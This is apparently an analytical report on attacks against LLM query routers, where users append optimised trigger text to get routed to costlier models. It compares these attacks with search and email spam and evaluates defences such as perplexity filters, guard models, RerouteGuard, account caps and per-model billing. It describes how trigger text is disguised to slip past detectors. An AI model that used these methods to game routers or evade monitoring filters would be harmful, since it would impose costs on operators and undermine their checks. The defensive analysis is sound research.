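These amounts are tiny for short questions. In the 2024 test of OpenRouter, GPT-4o answered 72 questions for 25 cents, or about a third of a cent each. Even if the application were free and the attack never failed, it would take nearly 300,000 such questions to gain $1,000. A $20 monthly subscription would become cheaper than buying the answers directly only after almost 5,800 questions in a month. People who would subscribe anyway have more reason to try the attack, because extra queries cost them nothing.

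Expensive queries are more tempting to exploit. Shafran and colleagues note that some cost several dollars. At $3 each, 330 queries would cost a free application about $1,000. Businesses that offer long tasks at a flat price therefore face more risk than those that answer short questions.

A reseller faces the same limit on each query but could handle far more queries. If it charges P, each successful query earns it P − X and saves the buyer Y − P, for a total of Y − X. It can also spread the cost of finding trigger text over all its customers' queries. But its discount must be large enough to make up for unreliable answers, and the operator could close the reseller's accounts at any time.

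A rival who wants to run up a company's bill doesn't need good answers, so the limit of Y − X doesn't apply. Each upgraded query costs the victim the difference between the strong and weak models' prices. On the *LLMRouterBench* tests that both models could take, for example, GPT-5 cost about six times as much as GPT-5-Chat. But the rival can also send long, difficult questions that the router would give to the strong model anyway. Shafran and colleagues call this an unconstrained attack, because the attacker is free to choose the questions.

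Trigger text is more useful to a rival who can add it to other people's queries. Zhang and colleagues imagine an attacker who intercepts and alters queries on their way to the service. That attacker could also read private conversations or change the questions, which would usually be worth more than making a competitor pay for a better model.

Companies that sell models have the motive closest to a website owner's, since they earn money every time a router chooses their model. They don't write users' queries, so they would have to influence the router in other ways, such as tuning a model for the benchmarks the router uses or corrupting the data it learns from. OpenAI says GPT-5's router learned partly from occasions when users switched models, and Elbakoury and colleagues warn that attackers could bias later training by sending large numbers of chosen queries. Such a scheme could earn a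 company far more than a third of a cent per question, because it could shift other people's traffic to the company's model for months.

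## Where a query differs from a web page

A site owner who stuffs a page with keywords and a customer who adds trigger text to a query are both trying to influence a hidden scoring rule, but under different conditions. The table lists the main differences and how each affects the likelihood that people will manipulate routers, compared with search engines.

| Property | Web page | Query | Manipulation of routers is |
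|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the signals | Partly other sites, through links | Mostly the user | more likely |
| Cost of reusing a trick | More links, domains or rented space | A few extra tokens | more likely |
| Feedback | Days or weeks later, as a rank | Immediate, often with the model's name | more likely |
| Audience for the added text | Human visitors | A model that can ignore it | more likely |
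| Visibility | Public and lasting, open to rivals' complaints | Private, and needs to work only once | more likely, though tricks spread more slowly |
| Reward | Visitors for as long as the rank lasts | One better answer | less likely |
| Honest alternative | Nobody sells the top unpaid result | The strong model is on sale | less likely |
| Identity | A new domain is cheap | Often an account and a bill | less likely |
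| Checking afterwards | No agreed right order | The operator can run the weak model | less likely |

### What makes routers easier to fool

A link farm's target gains rank roughly in proportion to the number of fake pages, so a spammer who wants more rank has to keep adding pages. Trigger text takes some effort to find but costs almost nothing to reuse. At the illustrative prices that Elbakoury and colleagues use for a top model, a 600-token question with a 400-token answer costs 1.5 cents. Thirty tokens of trigger text add 0.015 cents, or 1%, and a customer on a flat price pays nothing extra.

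If the service names the chosen model, the attacker also finds out immediately whether the text worked. Tang and colleagues checked four commercial routers (OpenRouter, Switchpoint, NotDiamond and Microsoft's) and found that all four list their models and identify the one that answered. They attribute this to billing, since customers who pay by model need to know what they are paying for. Users of flat-price applications have more to gain from fooling a router, but they often can't see which model it chose. A user who knows which router an application relies on can open an account with that router, develop the text, and then use it in the application. The text may work less well in the application, because the application adds its own instructions and settings.

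Spammers hid their keywords because visitors would have left a page full of gibberish. A query has no such visitors, and Shafran and colleagues point out that developers build language models to cope with noisy input, but routers can't. Attacks on neural rankers sometimes had to use natural-looking text, and Liu and colleagues' trigger text lost more than half of its successes when they made it look natural. Someone attacking a router faces such a loss only if the operator looks for odd text.

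A spam page must stay online to earn money, so competitors and journalists have time to examine it. J.C. Penney's links came to light this way, and Google could then take away the company's first place in search results. Outsiders normally can't see a query sent to a router, and by the time the operator looks at it, the user already has an answer that the operator can't take back.

Privacy also slows the spread of a trick, because users can't copy each other's queries. If someone publishes trigger text that works, the operator can read it too. Shafran and colleagues suggest that attackers might find ways to trick other users into including such text in their queries, but attackers who did this by, for example, posting a ready-made prompt on a website would lose the protection of privacy.

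### What helps the operator

A user's gain from fooling a router is limited because anyone can buy the strong model's answer. First place in the unpaid search results isn't for sale, so a site owner has to earn it or cheat. The user's gain also ends with that one answer, whereas a page that reaches first place can attract visitors for months.

Accounts also help detect manipulation, because they link queries that look harmless individually. Ten strange tokens in front of a tax question may be a pasting error, but the same ten in front of a recipe request from the same person are much harder to explain as a mistake.

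It is also cheap to check the router's choices by rerunning a sample of the strong model's queries on the weak model. If the strong model costs 25 times as much, rerunning 1% of its queries adds 0.04% to its bill. Suppose the weak model would have been good enough for 10% of the sample last month and 15% this month. With 1,000 queries in each sample, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times. Elbakoury and colleagues note that unnecessary use of the strong model is otherwise easy to miss, because the answers stay good while the costs rise.

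Judging the weak model's answers is harder than producing them. Elbakoury and colleagues tested automatic checkers on answers from very small models. One checker accepted answers when its confidence was at least 90 out of 100, and 81% of the answers it accepted were wrong. A simpler program that compared answers with a source text accepted no wrong answers, but it accepted only 27% of all the answers. An operator who relied on the first checker would greatly overestimate what the weak model can handle, and might accuse honest users of wasting the strong model.

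A cascade tries the weak model first, checks its answer, and calls the strong model only if that answer looks unreliable. Elbakoury and colleagues ran a cascade on 1,319 school mathematics questions, with GPT-6 Luna as the cheap model and GPT-6.1 Sol as the expensive one. It answered 97.95% correctly, compared with 97.88% for Sol alone, at less than half the cost. To get an upgrade, a user would have to make Luna's answer look unreliable, and text that only makes the question look difficult might not do that. Elbakoury and colleagues didn't test the cascade against trigger text, though, and a user might find words that make the checker reject any answer.

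### A score without links

The history of link spam is irrelevant to router attacks, which use free text that the attacker has optimised against a surrogate. Link counting and TrustRank both relied on evidence that the page's author had not written, whereas most of what a router scores comes from the person who wants the upgrade.

The closest substitute is metadata from the application. Elbakoury and colleagues recommend routing by validated metadata, such as the task type declared by the calling program and the customer's account tier, so that a user's words can't relax the rules. Adding text to a query doesn't change this metadata, but it is too coarse to replace the text. Two questions from the same homework app have the same metadata, even if one is a simple sum and the other asks for a proof.

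The objection is weaker for content spam, since keyword stuffing also used free text. The search record lacks evidence that spammers optimised their text against a copy of the ranking system, as researchers have done with neural rankers. Email spam is a closer precedent for that method.

### Good words in email

An email filter scores a message its sender wrote and compares the score with a threshold. Like a query sent to a router, the message doesn't have to outrank others. Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) measured how many innocent words a spammer would need to add to get a message through.

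They trained two filters on messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was a naive Bayes filter, the most popular type at the time, which calculates

score = log(P(spam)/P(legitimate)) + Σ log(P(w | spam)/P(w | legitimate)),

where the sum runs over the features w of the message, such as the words in it. A "good" word is more common in legitimate mail, so its term is negative and lowers the score. The other filter, known as maximum entropy, also adds up weights but learns them by predicting the labels directly. Lowd and Meek set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they put down partly to users' labelling mistakes. They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Any list of words whose weights add up to −1 would therefore get half of the blocked spam through.

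| How the spammer chose the words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | made things worse | made things worse | none |
| Common English words | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 | none |
| Words much commoner in ordinary English than in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 | none |
| Quick search using the filter's decisions | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
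| Thorough search using the filter's decisions | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

The spammer in the third row of the table is effectively using a surrogate. They estimate the filter's weights without contacting it, by comparing a public archive of spam with public collections of ordinary English. The results transferred unevenly, as they do between routers. Reuters news articles were the best source of words against naive Bayes (112 words) but the worst against maximum entropy (735). The reverse was true of messages from Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups.

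Wittel and Wu argued in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004) that the variety of filters made a single attack less likely to work on all of them. Variety protects better against spammers, who want to reach everybody, than against a customer who needs to fool only one router.

For the searches in the last two rows, the spammer first finds a message that the filter only just blocks. They add dictionary words to it one at a time, and any word that gets it through counts as good. The thorough version also compares the good words with spammy ones to find which good words have the largest weights. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many messages the spammer wants to send. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million past a filter, but thought 10,000 too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

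The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, but nine well-chosen words were enough to defeat it. It relied more heavily on a few words than naive Bayes did. When Lowd and Meek retrained it to use smaller weights, attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to fool than naive Bayes. An operator who chooses a router by its accuracy on queries that nobody has manipulated could also end up with the one that is easier to manipulate.

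Random words backfired because spammers had been adding them for years, and the filters had learned to associate them with spam. Random tokens still work on some of the RouteLLM routers, which were trained on ordinary conversations that presumably contained little such text. This weakness may therefore disappear once routers are trained on manipulated queries.

### Spammers with their own filter

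The good-word experiments were simulations, but working spammers used a similar method. In August 2010, Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues gained access to 16 servers behind Cutwail, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam for paying customers. Their paper, *The Underground Economy of Spam*, reports that each server controlling the network ran its own copy of SpamAssassin, a free spam filter. Cutwail's software automatically tested every new message on the filter, and the customer could revise the message until it passed. The hijacked computers then varied the text so that each recipient got a slightly different version.

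SpamAssassin stood in for filters that the spammers couldn't inspect, although some of the targets may have used the same program. The spammers had good reason to test locally, because only 3.5% of mail servers notified the sender when they flagged a message's content. Mail servers accepted about 30% of the 1.7 trillion messages that the network tried to send. That rate doesn't show how well the revisions worked, because more than half of the errors came from invalid addresses and some of the accepted messages probably ended up in junk folders.

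Cutwail also shows that tiny gains can be worth pursuing. Sending a million spam messages cost $100 to $500, or 0.01 to 0.05 cents each, and much less in bulk. Stone-Gross and colleagues estimate that Cutwail's operators still made between $1.7 million and $4.2 million in a little over a year. A customer who fools a router can gain up to about a third of a cent on a short question, more than a spammer paid to send a message. But a spammer could send billions of messages to strangers, while an ordinary customer has a limited number of questions to ask. A reseller is closer to the spammer's position because it collects other people's questions.

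### Retraining as a countermeasure

Frequent retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective. They added good words to the spam in a set of 5,000 messages, retrained the filters with these messages included, and tested them on another 5,000. Before retraining, the added words had reduced the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 99.9%. After retraining, the filters blocked almost exactly as much spam as they had before the attack, whether or not the spam contained good words.

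The test favoured the defenders because the retrained filters faced the same word lists they had just been trained on, and no spammer searched for new ones. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that retraining is faster than the search for new words. That may not hold for routers. Shafran and colleagues needed between 6 and 31 minutes on average to find a trigger text, depending on the surrogate, so even the slowest search could produce about 46 new texts a day. Even if an operator retrained a router every night, the router would have to resist texts it had not been trained on.

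Retraining can also hurt honest users. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) discusses an experiment in which manipulated training messages made a filter more likely to block legitimate mail. A router can safely learn to ignore strings of random tokens, because honest users rarely type them. But honest users do type mathematical words, which Kassem and colleagues found could change nearly every routing decision. If a router learned to discount those words, it might send hard mathematics questions to the weak model.

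Retraining also needs a supply of correct labels. Hotmail had volunteers who marked messages as spam or legitimate, but a router's users have no reason to report that they got a better model than they needed. The operator could get labels by running the weak model on a sample of the strong model's queries, if it had a reliable way to check the answers. That would be a change from the routing systems that Elbakoury and colleagues reviewed, which all learned from a fixed set of data.

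Lowd and Meek also considered detecting the added words instead of retraining. They expected a filter that looked for lists of unrelated words to fail, because a spammer could search the web for ordinary paragraphs containing the same words, or generate some with a language model.

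## Tests of filters that look for manipulated queries

A router operator can filter queries for trigger text before they reach the router. The filter has to be cheap because, as Shafran and colleagues point out, one that costs as much as a strong-model answer would defeat the purpose of routing. It also has to avoid flagging unmanipulated queries, which several of the filters below failed to do.

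### Perplexity

Much trigger text looks like gibberish, so an obvious test is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens,

PPL = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log P(token i | the tokens before it)).

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Shafran and colleagues calculated perplexity with GPT-2, a small, old model that takes little compute to run. They tested the filter on GSM8K math problems, using one trigger text from the similarity-weighted router. A threshold of 55 flagged 97% of the manipulated queries and 3% of the unmanipulated ones.

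They then changed the attack to favour ordinary-looking text. The search now maximised

S(c‖x) − 0.01 · |PPL(c) − ρ|,

where ρ is the average perplexity of 100 honest mathematics problems. The attacker aims for a typical value rather than the lowest possible one, because text that is too predictable also stands out. At the same threshold of 55, the filter caught none of the manipulated queries.

That zero comes from a single trigger text. Over ten texts per router, perplexity still gave a weak signal on the mathematics problems, where a random manipulated query had a higher perplexity than a random honest one 66% to 71% of the time. On MMLU and MT-Bench the figure was 50% to 55%, hardly better than chance.

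The disguise made the attack less effective. For an attacker who can read the router's scores, the average upgrade rate over the four routers and three question sets fell from 94% to 81%. For the BERT classifier on MMLU, it fell from 100% to 66%. A perplexity filter can therefore reduce the damage a little even when attackers know how to get past it, but only if the operator keeps it running and accepts its false alarms.

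A perplexity filter's results depend heavily on its threshold. Zhang and colleagues set theirs at 223.59, which they describe as the highest perplexity among their unmanipulated queries. The filter caught only about 6% of the GSM8K queries containing garbled text produced by the same kind of search, and none of those from MMLU. They chose a high threshold to spare honest users, yet their accuracy figures imply that the filter flagged about 14% of the unmanipulated questions in a test set drawn largely from real conversations. A threshold that suits exam questions may therefore not suit chat.

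The filter caught none of the readable trigger text. On GSM8K, that text raised average perplexity only from 38.6 to 44.4, while garbled text raised it to 113. The readable text also made queries about 250 characters longer, but many unmanipulated queries are long too.

### Asking another model

Shafran and colleagues considered having a language model judge whether each query looks natural, or paraphrase each query to remove odd strings. They tested neither, mainly because both need an extra model call for every query. The operator in the earlier examples sends 5% of queries to a strong model that costs 25 times as much as the weak one, so the average query costs as much as 2.2 weak-model answers. An extra call to the weak model would raise this to 3.2, an increase of 45%. An extra call to the strong model would raise it to 27.2, more than the 25 it would cost to send every query to the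 strong model without a router.

A yes-or-no check would cost less than a paraphrase because it produces almost no output, instead of writing out the whole query again. The objection is also weaker than it was in January 2025, because OpenRouter's current router already runs a fast model on each request to rate its difficulty, and that model could presumably look for trigger text at the same time.

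But an attacker can also optimise text until it looks natural to a language model. Paraphrasing a query may also make the answer worse, because models are sensitive to wording. An operator could avoid this by showing the paraphrase only to the router and sending the original query to the chosen model. A faithful paraphrase would still keep any mathematical words that a user had added, and Kassem and colleagues found that such words mislead routers too.

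Zhang and colleagues tested two ready-made guard models from Meta. Llama Guard looks for unsafe content. It did no better than chance, which is unsurprising because trigger text is rarely itself unsafe. Prompt Guard looks for attempts to override a model's instructions or safety rules. It reduced the attacks' average success to about 4%, but it also flagged nearly every unmanipulated query.

### Voting and added spaces

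An operator could combine several routers so that the others outvote one fooled by trigger text. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having the four RouteLLM routers decide by majority, and 99% to 100% of the manipulated queries still reached the strong model. The vote did worse than some routers did alone. For example, when queries contained garbled text from the score-based search, the LLM scorer alone sent 86% of them to the strong model, while the vote sent 99%.

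Zhang and colleagues conclude that trigger text transfers between routers. That is part of the explanation, but voting would have failed even if the routers had made their mistakes independently. Suppose that the text fools each router with probability p, and that three of the four have to choose the strong model. The attack then succeeds with probability

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴.

Voting makes the more common outcome even more common, so it helps only against attacks that usually fail. An attack that succeeds 30% of the time without voting succeeds only 8% of the time with it, but one that succeeds 90% of the time without voting succeeds 95% of the time with it. Voting is also slow, since the similarity-weighted router took eight seconds per query in these tests.

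Tang and colleagues tried breaking up their suffix with spaces and describe the effect as slight. The table shows the strong-model share, with their earlier results for unaltered queries added for comparison.

| Router | Questions | No suffix | Suffix | Suffix with added spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | MT-Bench-101 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| BERT classifier | ArenaHard | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
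| GraphRouter | MT-Bench-101 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| GraphRouter | ArenaHard | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| RouterDC | MT-Bench-101 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RouterDC | ArenaHard | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

RouterDC already sent nearly every query to its strong models, so we can learn almost nothing about the defence from its two results. For GraphRouter on ArenaHard, the spaces undid 10 of the 16 percentage points that the suffix had added. They did little or nothing in the other three cases. The test also favoured the defender, because Tang and colleagues knew where the suffix was. An operator, who would not know this, would have to put spaces throughout the query.

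### A detector trained on trigger text

RerouteGuard (Zhang et al., January 2026) is the only one of these filters designed for routers. It learns to detect whether two queries are of the same kind.

The unmanipulated examples were 11,557 questions that all four RouteLLM routers had scored in the bottom half. Zhang and colleagues generated 50 trigger texts with each of three published attacks, using 30 for training, 10 for tuning and 10 for the final test. They added these texts to the start of the questions and arranged the manipulated and unmanipulated queries in pairs. They labeled a pair 0 if both queries were of the same kind and 1 if it was mixed. About half of the mixed pairs contain the same question with and without trigger text, so the detector has to distinguish them by the added text rather than the topic.

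A small language model, the shared encoder, turns each query in a pair into a list of numbers. A classifier then compares the two lists and predicts the label. Training minimises

0.65 · L(pair) + 0.35 · L(contrast).

The first part penalises wrong labels. The contrastive part makes queries of the same kind end up close together. For a query i and another query j of the same kind, it is

−log[exp(sim(i, j)/T) / Σ wᵢₖ · exp(sim(i, k)/T)],

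averaged over all such j. Here sim measures how similar two lists are, T is a constant, and the sum runs over the other queries k in the comparison. The weight w is larger for mixed pairs that the classifier gets wrong. This part of the loss falls as i moves closer to j and further from queries of the other kind.

When a new query arrives, RerouteGuard pairs it with four honest queries from the training data. It blocks the query if it classifies at least three of the four pairs as mixed. This takes 0.009 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds for the fastest of the four routers.

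Accuracy was 99% or 100% on all four test sets. Zhang and colleagues measured rerouting on one of them, and there the attacks' success rate fell to zero for every router. The false-positive rate is less certain. The average is below 2.5% according to the paper's introduction, but below 4% according to its conclusion. The MMLU and GSM8K test sets also had only 100 honest queries each, so a filter could flag none of them and still have a true false-positive rate of about 3%.

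In a separate test, the filter correctly passed 96% of 11,421 honest questions that all four routers had scored in the top half. It wrongly flagged the other 4%, or roughly 460 questions. Zhang and colleagues call this almost no impact, but high-scoring questions are the ones most likely to need the strong model.

A change in traffic can easily make such a filter unreliable. Zhang and colleagues trained a simpler version of the detector on single queries instead of pairs. It was as accurate as the paired version on questions like those in its training data, but it flagged more than 85% of honest queries on MMLU and GSM8K. Comparing pairs solved the problem for these exam questions, but an operator whose users paste in code or legal contracts would need to test the filter on those.

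### When attackers know about the detector

Zhang and colleagues also redesigned two of the attacks to get past RerouteGuard. In one, the attacker sees the router's score and the detector's estimate G of the probability that a text is manipulated, and searches for the trigger text t that maximises

P(strong model | t) − 0.5 · G(t).

None of these attacks succeeded. But the search tested the trigger text alone, while the detector receives it attached to a question. A search on complete queries might do better.

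The other attacker has full access to the detector and uses its gradients. This attack succeeded on 26% to 32% of queries, depending on the router, compared with 86% to 99% when there was no detector. The success rate may be too low, because the paper's formula for the attack contains the term

−log(G(t‖q) + ε),

where q is the question and ε is a tiny constant. The attacker minimises this term, which would make G larger and the text easier to detect. Perhaps G stands for the probability that the query is honest in this formula, or there is a slip in the notation. If the experiment used the formula as printed with the earlier meaning of G, the attack was working against itself.

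Even a 30% success rate may be enough for a patient user. RerouteGuard drops a flagged query, so the user can tell it failed and try again with different trigger text. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance, at least one of five attempts would succeed 83% of the time.

The trigger texts in the main test were new to the detector, but they came from the same three attack methods as the training texts. Nobody seems to have published a test of RerouteGuard on later attacks. The suffixes from Tang and colleagues would be a natural test, because they go at the end of a query and RerouteGuard was trained on text placed at the beginning. It also takes at most 256 tokens. If it cuts off the rest, as such encoders usually do, a suffix on a longer query would be cut off too.

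### Filters for cascades

In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) attacked cascades by adding a suffix to the query, and tested three lightweight filters that remove suspicious text. One used perplexity, one looked for hand-written patterns of abnormal text, and one measured characters per token, which is low for gibberish because gibberish breaks into many short tokens. The table shows the results on a set of news headlines at the weakest and strongest settings.

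| Filter | Attacks stopped, weakest setting | Honest queries harmed | Attacks stopped, strongest setting | Honest queries harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 14% to 17% | 6.6% | 59% to 63% | 24.8% |
| Abnormal patterns | 4% to 16% | 2.0% | 22% to 27% | 6.5% |
| Characters per token | 31% to 34% | 14.7% | 77% to 81% | 45.5% |

The filters performed this badly even though the attack was not designed to evade them. In another test, Sun and colleagues measured the cost of an attack meant to send every query to the larger model. It raised the average cost from 13.4 to 22.5 units. The pattern filter reduced this to 17.4, the perplexity filter to 18.5 and the character count to 20.4. The pattern filter saved the most money here although it stopped the fewest attacks in the table, so an operator who wants to limit costs should measure them directly.

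Adding random noise to the numbers that represent the suffix did not help on the headlines, where the cost rose slightly to 22.9.

A text filter also can't detect a trigger in an image. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Deferral*, put a patterned border around images to make a cascade's weak model less confident in its answers. JPEG compression weakened the attack more than adding noise or reducing the number of colours, but none of the three restored normal behaviour. Cropping would remove the border, but an attacker could instead spread the pattern over the whole image, which also worked, but less well.

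### How many alarms would be right

In the tests of RerouteGuard, half of the queries were manipulated. Real traffic probably contains far fewer. Let π be the share of queries that are manipulated, r the share of those that the filter catches, and f the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are right is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Suppose that the filter catches 99% of manipulated queries, wrongly flags 2.5% of honest ones, and sees a million queries.

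| Manipulated queries | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 495,000 | 12,500 | 97.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 99,000 | 22,500 | 81.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 24,750 | 28.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 24,975 | 3.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 24,998 | 0.4% |

If one query in 1,000 is manipulated, catching the last 1% of manipulated queries would hardly raise the share of correct alarms, because nearly all the errors are honest queries flagged by mistake. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be correct. Confirming a rate that low takes thousands of honest queries, and most of these tests used only about 100.

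The filter may not be worth running. The strong model costs 25 times as much as the weak one, so each upgrade adds the price of 24 weak-model answers, and 1,000 manipulated queries add the price of 24,000. The operator who sends 5% of traffic to the strong model spends the equivalent of 2.2 million weak-model answers on the million queries, so manipulation adds about 1% to the bill.

### What to do with a flagged query

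RerouteGuard blocks flagged queries. In the example with one manipulated query in 1,000, this would leave 24,975 honest queries unanswered to stop 990 manipulated ones. Shafran and colleagues mention the option of sending flagged queries to the weak model instead. Most honest queries were going there anyway, so only those that needed the strong model would get worse answers. If 5% of honest queries need it, a false-positive rate of 2.5% would affect about 1,250 queries, and the 4% rate that Zhang and colleagues found for hard questions would affect about 2,000.

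This could cause a problem later if the operator retrains the router on its own records. Elbakoury and colleagues warn that if a router rarely tries a type of query on another model, it gets few examples of that model succeeding, which reinforces its original mistake. The router could then keep sending honest queries with unusual wording to the weak model.

A filter also shouldn't send a harmful request to the weak model if the attacker was trying to reach that model. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) studied a related problem with AI agents that come across malicious instructions in a tool's output. When an agent noticed the instructions, another model took over. In estimates based on logged runs, an attack that made one agent notice the instructions less often raised or lowered harm, depending on which model took over. An operator therefore can't judge from a detector's accuracy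 alone whether acting on its alarms will help.

*HoneyRoute* (2026) describes a system that diverts suspicious traffic to a decoy, an imitation of the real model, and records what the attacker does. In one test it caught all the attacks but also flagged 8% of harmless traffic. At that rate, about 80,000 harmless queries in the example above would go to the decoy. That might be acceptable for studying attackers, but saving 1% of a bill doesn't justify treating customers this way.

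The operator could also give flagged queries a second, more careful check. The filter would flag 25,965 queries, so a full weak-model call for each would cost slightly more than the manipulation. A short yes-or-no check could be worthwhile if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first filter.

### Routers that resist manipulation

A router that ignored trigger text would not need a filter. The usual way to train one would be to choose its parameters θ to minimise

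the average over queries x of max over t of L(S_θ(t‖x), y),

where t is trigger text, y is the correct decision for the original query, and L measures the error. In practice, the developer would keep searching for text that fools the current router and add it to the training data, much as Lowd and Meek retrained their spam filters on messages with good words. The manipulated queries that Zhang and colleagues made for RerouteGuard would be a start. But no one appears to have published a query router trained this way by the end of 2026, and Elbakoury and colleagues found that none of the routing systems in their review dealt with manipulation.

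Proofs that a router will resist manipulated queries are further off. The nearest work, *CertMoE* (2026), concerns mixtures of experts, which choose between parts of a single model. It proves that if an attacker changes no more than a set number of tokens, the model will use only experts from a known pool, and then checks whether any combination from that pool could change the answer. A similar proof for a router with many models might guarantee that a query never reaches the three most expensive ones. If the router had only two models and the pool included both, the proof would rule out neither. A limit on changed tokens also suits attacks that replace tokens better than attacks that add trigger text, because adding ten tokens to the front of a query shifts all the others.

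A guarantee against added text is possible in principle. Suppose a router scores many random samples of m tokens from a query, keeping them in order, and takes the average, s, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker adds a tokens to a query of n tokens, the chance that a sample contains none of them is

q = [n(n − 1)…(n − m + 1)] / [(n + a)(n + a − 1)…(n + a − m + 1)].

Samples without added tokens score s on average, as before, and the others can score at most 1. The new average is therefore at most

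q · s + (1 − q).

For a query of 100 tokens, with ten added tokens and samples of five, q is 0.62. A query that originally scored 0.30 could then reach no more than 0.57, whatever the attacker wrote. But a router that uses only five tokens at a time would estimate difficulty poorly, and larger samples weaken the guarantee. Shorter queries also weaken it. A 30-token query with the same original score could reach 0.85.

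## Limits on accounts, spending and feedback

A filter has to tell manipulated queries from honest ones, but an operator can also limit how much anyone can gain from a query, or how much it can cost, without making that judgment. The table shows how far operators and researchers have taken each of these defences, and the similar measures search companies took.

| Defence | Status at the end of 2026 | Counterpart in search |
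|---|---|---|
| Capping each account's use of the strong model | Only proposed, though providers limit total volume | Penalties on whole sites |
| Charging the user for the model chosen | Used in practice | None for unpaid results |
| Routing on task type or account tier | Partly used, through lists of allowed models | Links and trusted seed pages |
| Trying the weak model first | Tested, and attacks succeeded | Judging results by clicks |
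| Rerunning upgraded queries on the weak model | Only proposed | Human reviewers |
| Replacing the router or choosing one at random | Replacement used, random choice only proposed | Ranking updates, and the patent on delayed rank changes |
| Hiding which model answered | Used in some applications | Keeping the ranking formula secret |

### Caps on each account

Suppose a weak answer costs 1 unit and a strong one costs 20. An operator who sends 20% of queries to the strong model pays an average of

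0.2 · 20 + 0.8 · 1 = 4.8

units per query. Now suppose that manipulators send 5% of the traffic and reach the strong model with 90% of their queries. Those queries cost 18.1 units each on average, and the overall mean rises by 14%, to 5.47. If no account may use the strong model for more than 40% of its queries, the manipulators' queries cost 8.6 units each and the overall mean is 4.99, only 4% above its original level.

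Shafran and colleagues proposed user-specific limits but did not test them. They noted that an attacker could open new accounts, even one for every query. A percentage cap means little until an account has sent a few queries, so this example applies the cap only after each account's first 20. One person sends all the manipulated queries, 1,000 a month, split equally among several accounts.

| Accounts | Manipulator's strong-model share | Rise in the operator's mean cost |
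|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 4% |
| 10 | 50% | 6% |
| 25 | 65% | 9% |
| 50 | 90% | 14% |

With 50 accounts, the cap never takes effect. PageRank had the same weakness, because it gave every new page some rank automatically. The operator could follow TrustRank's example and withhold strong answers from new accounts until they earn some trust, but then honest newcomers with hard questions would get weak answers.

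A manipulator who pays a flat price doesn't need a second account to get 900 strong answers under a 40% cap. They can send 1,250 extra easy questions without trigger text, which brings the total to 2,250. The operator then pays 19,350 units, more than the 18,100 it would pay with no cap.

A fixed number of strong answers per month avoids this problem, because asking easy questions doesn't raise the limit. If the limit is 400, the manipulator needs three accounts to get 900 strong answers. At the prices in the 2024 test of OpenRouter, the 500 extra answers were worth less than $2 for short questions, so nobody would buy two more $20 subscriptions to get them. Extra accounts could be worthwhile if they were free, or if the manipulator had long tasks that cost dollars each.

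Microsoft instead applies one tokens-per-minute limit to all traffic through a router deployment, and tells developers not to set separate limits for the models behind it. This restricts the number of tokens but not the price of each one. In the example, the same number of queries could cost anywhere from 1 to 20 units each without exceeding such a limit.

A quota on the weak model can raise costs. Elbakoury and colleagues note that when a provider's quota on one model runs out, traffic may have to move to a more expensive one. A hostile sender could in principle use up the weak model's quota with easy questions, so that honest users' queries go to the strong model. This attack would not require adding trigger text to any query.

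Caps also affect honest users who ask hard questions. Suppose a tenth of honest traffic comes from people who need the strong model for 65% of their questions, while everyone else needs it for 15%. The average is still 20%. A 40% cap would give the first group weak answers to a quarter of their questions, which is one in eight of all the hard questions that honest users ask.

The mean cost would fall to 4.54 units, below the 4.8 that the operator paid before any attack. Nearly half of the saving would come from giving honest users worse answers, so an operator who looked only at cost would overestimate how well the cap worked.

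Average quality might not reveal the harm either. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of a cheap model that meets a 99% accuracy target by answering 99% of questions correctly, but gets every question about a certain kind of medication interaction wrong. An operator therefore has to measure the effect of a cap separately for the people most likely to reach it.

Shafran and colleagues also suggest adjusting each user's threshold so that a steady share of their queries goes to the strong model. If someone added the same trigger text to every query, their threshold would rise along with their scores, and they would gain little or nothing. They could still add it only to the questions they cared about most, but this would change which questions went to the strong model rather than how many. The drawback is that a physicist and a person asking for recipes would have the same share of their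 queries sent to the strong model.

### Charging for the model chosen

OpenRouter adds no routing fee and charges the standard price of the model that answers. Microsoft charges the chosen model's price plus a fee for the router to process the prompt, according to InfoQ (2026). Because both charge the price of the model that answers, fooling the router brings no gain from arbitrage.

But the customer is usually a developer, who bears the risk if the application charges its users a flat price. An attacker who steals a developer's access key can also spend that developer's money.

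A flat-price application can pass on part of the cost instead. If it charges s units extra for each strong answer, users gain from an upgrade only if the better answer is worth more than s to them, and the operator loses 19 − s on each unnecessary upgrade. The operator could also give each user a monthly allowance of credits, with a strong answer using 20 and a weak one using 1. With 9,600 credits, twice what the average user uses on 1,000 questions, a manipulator who reaches the strong model 90% of the time runs out after about 530 questions. Asking extra easy questions doesn't help, because they also use credits.

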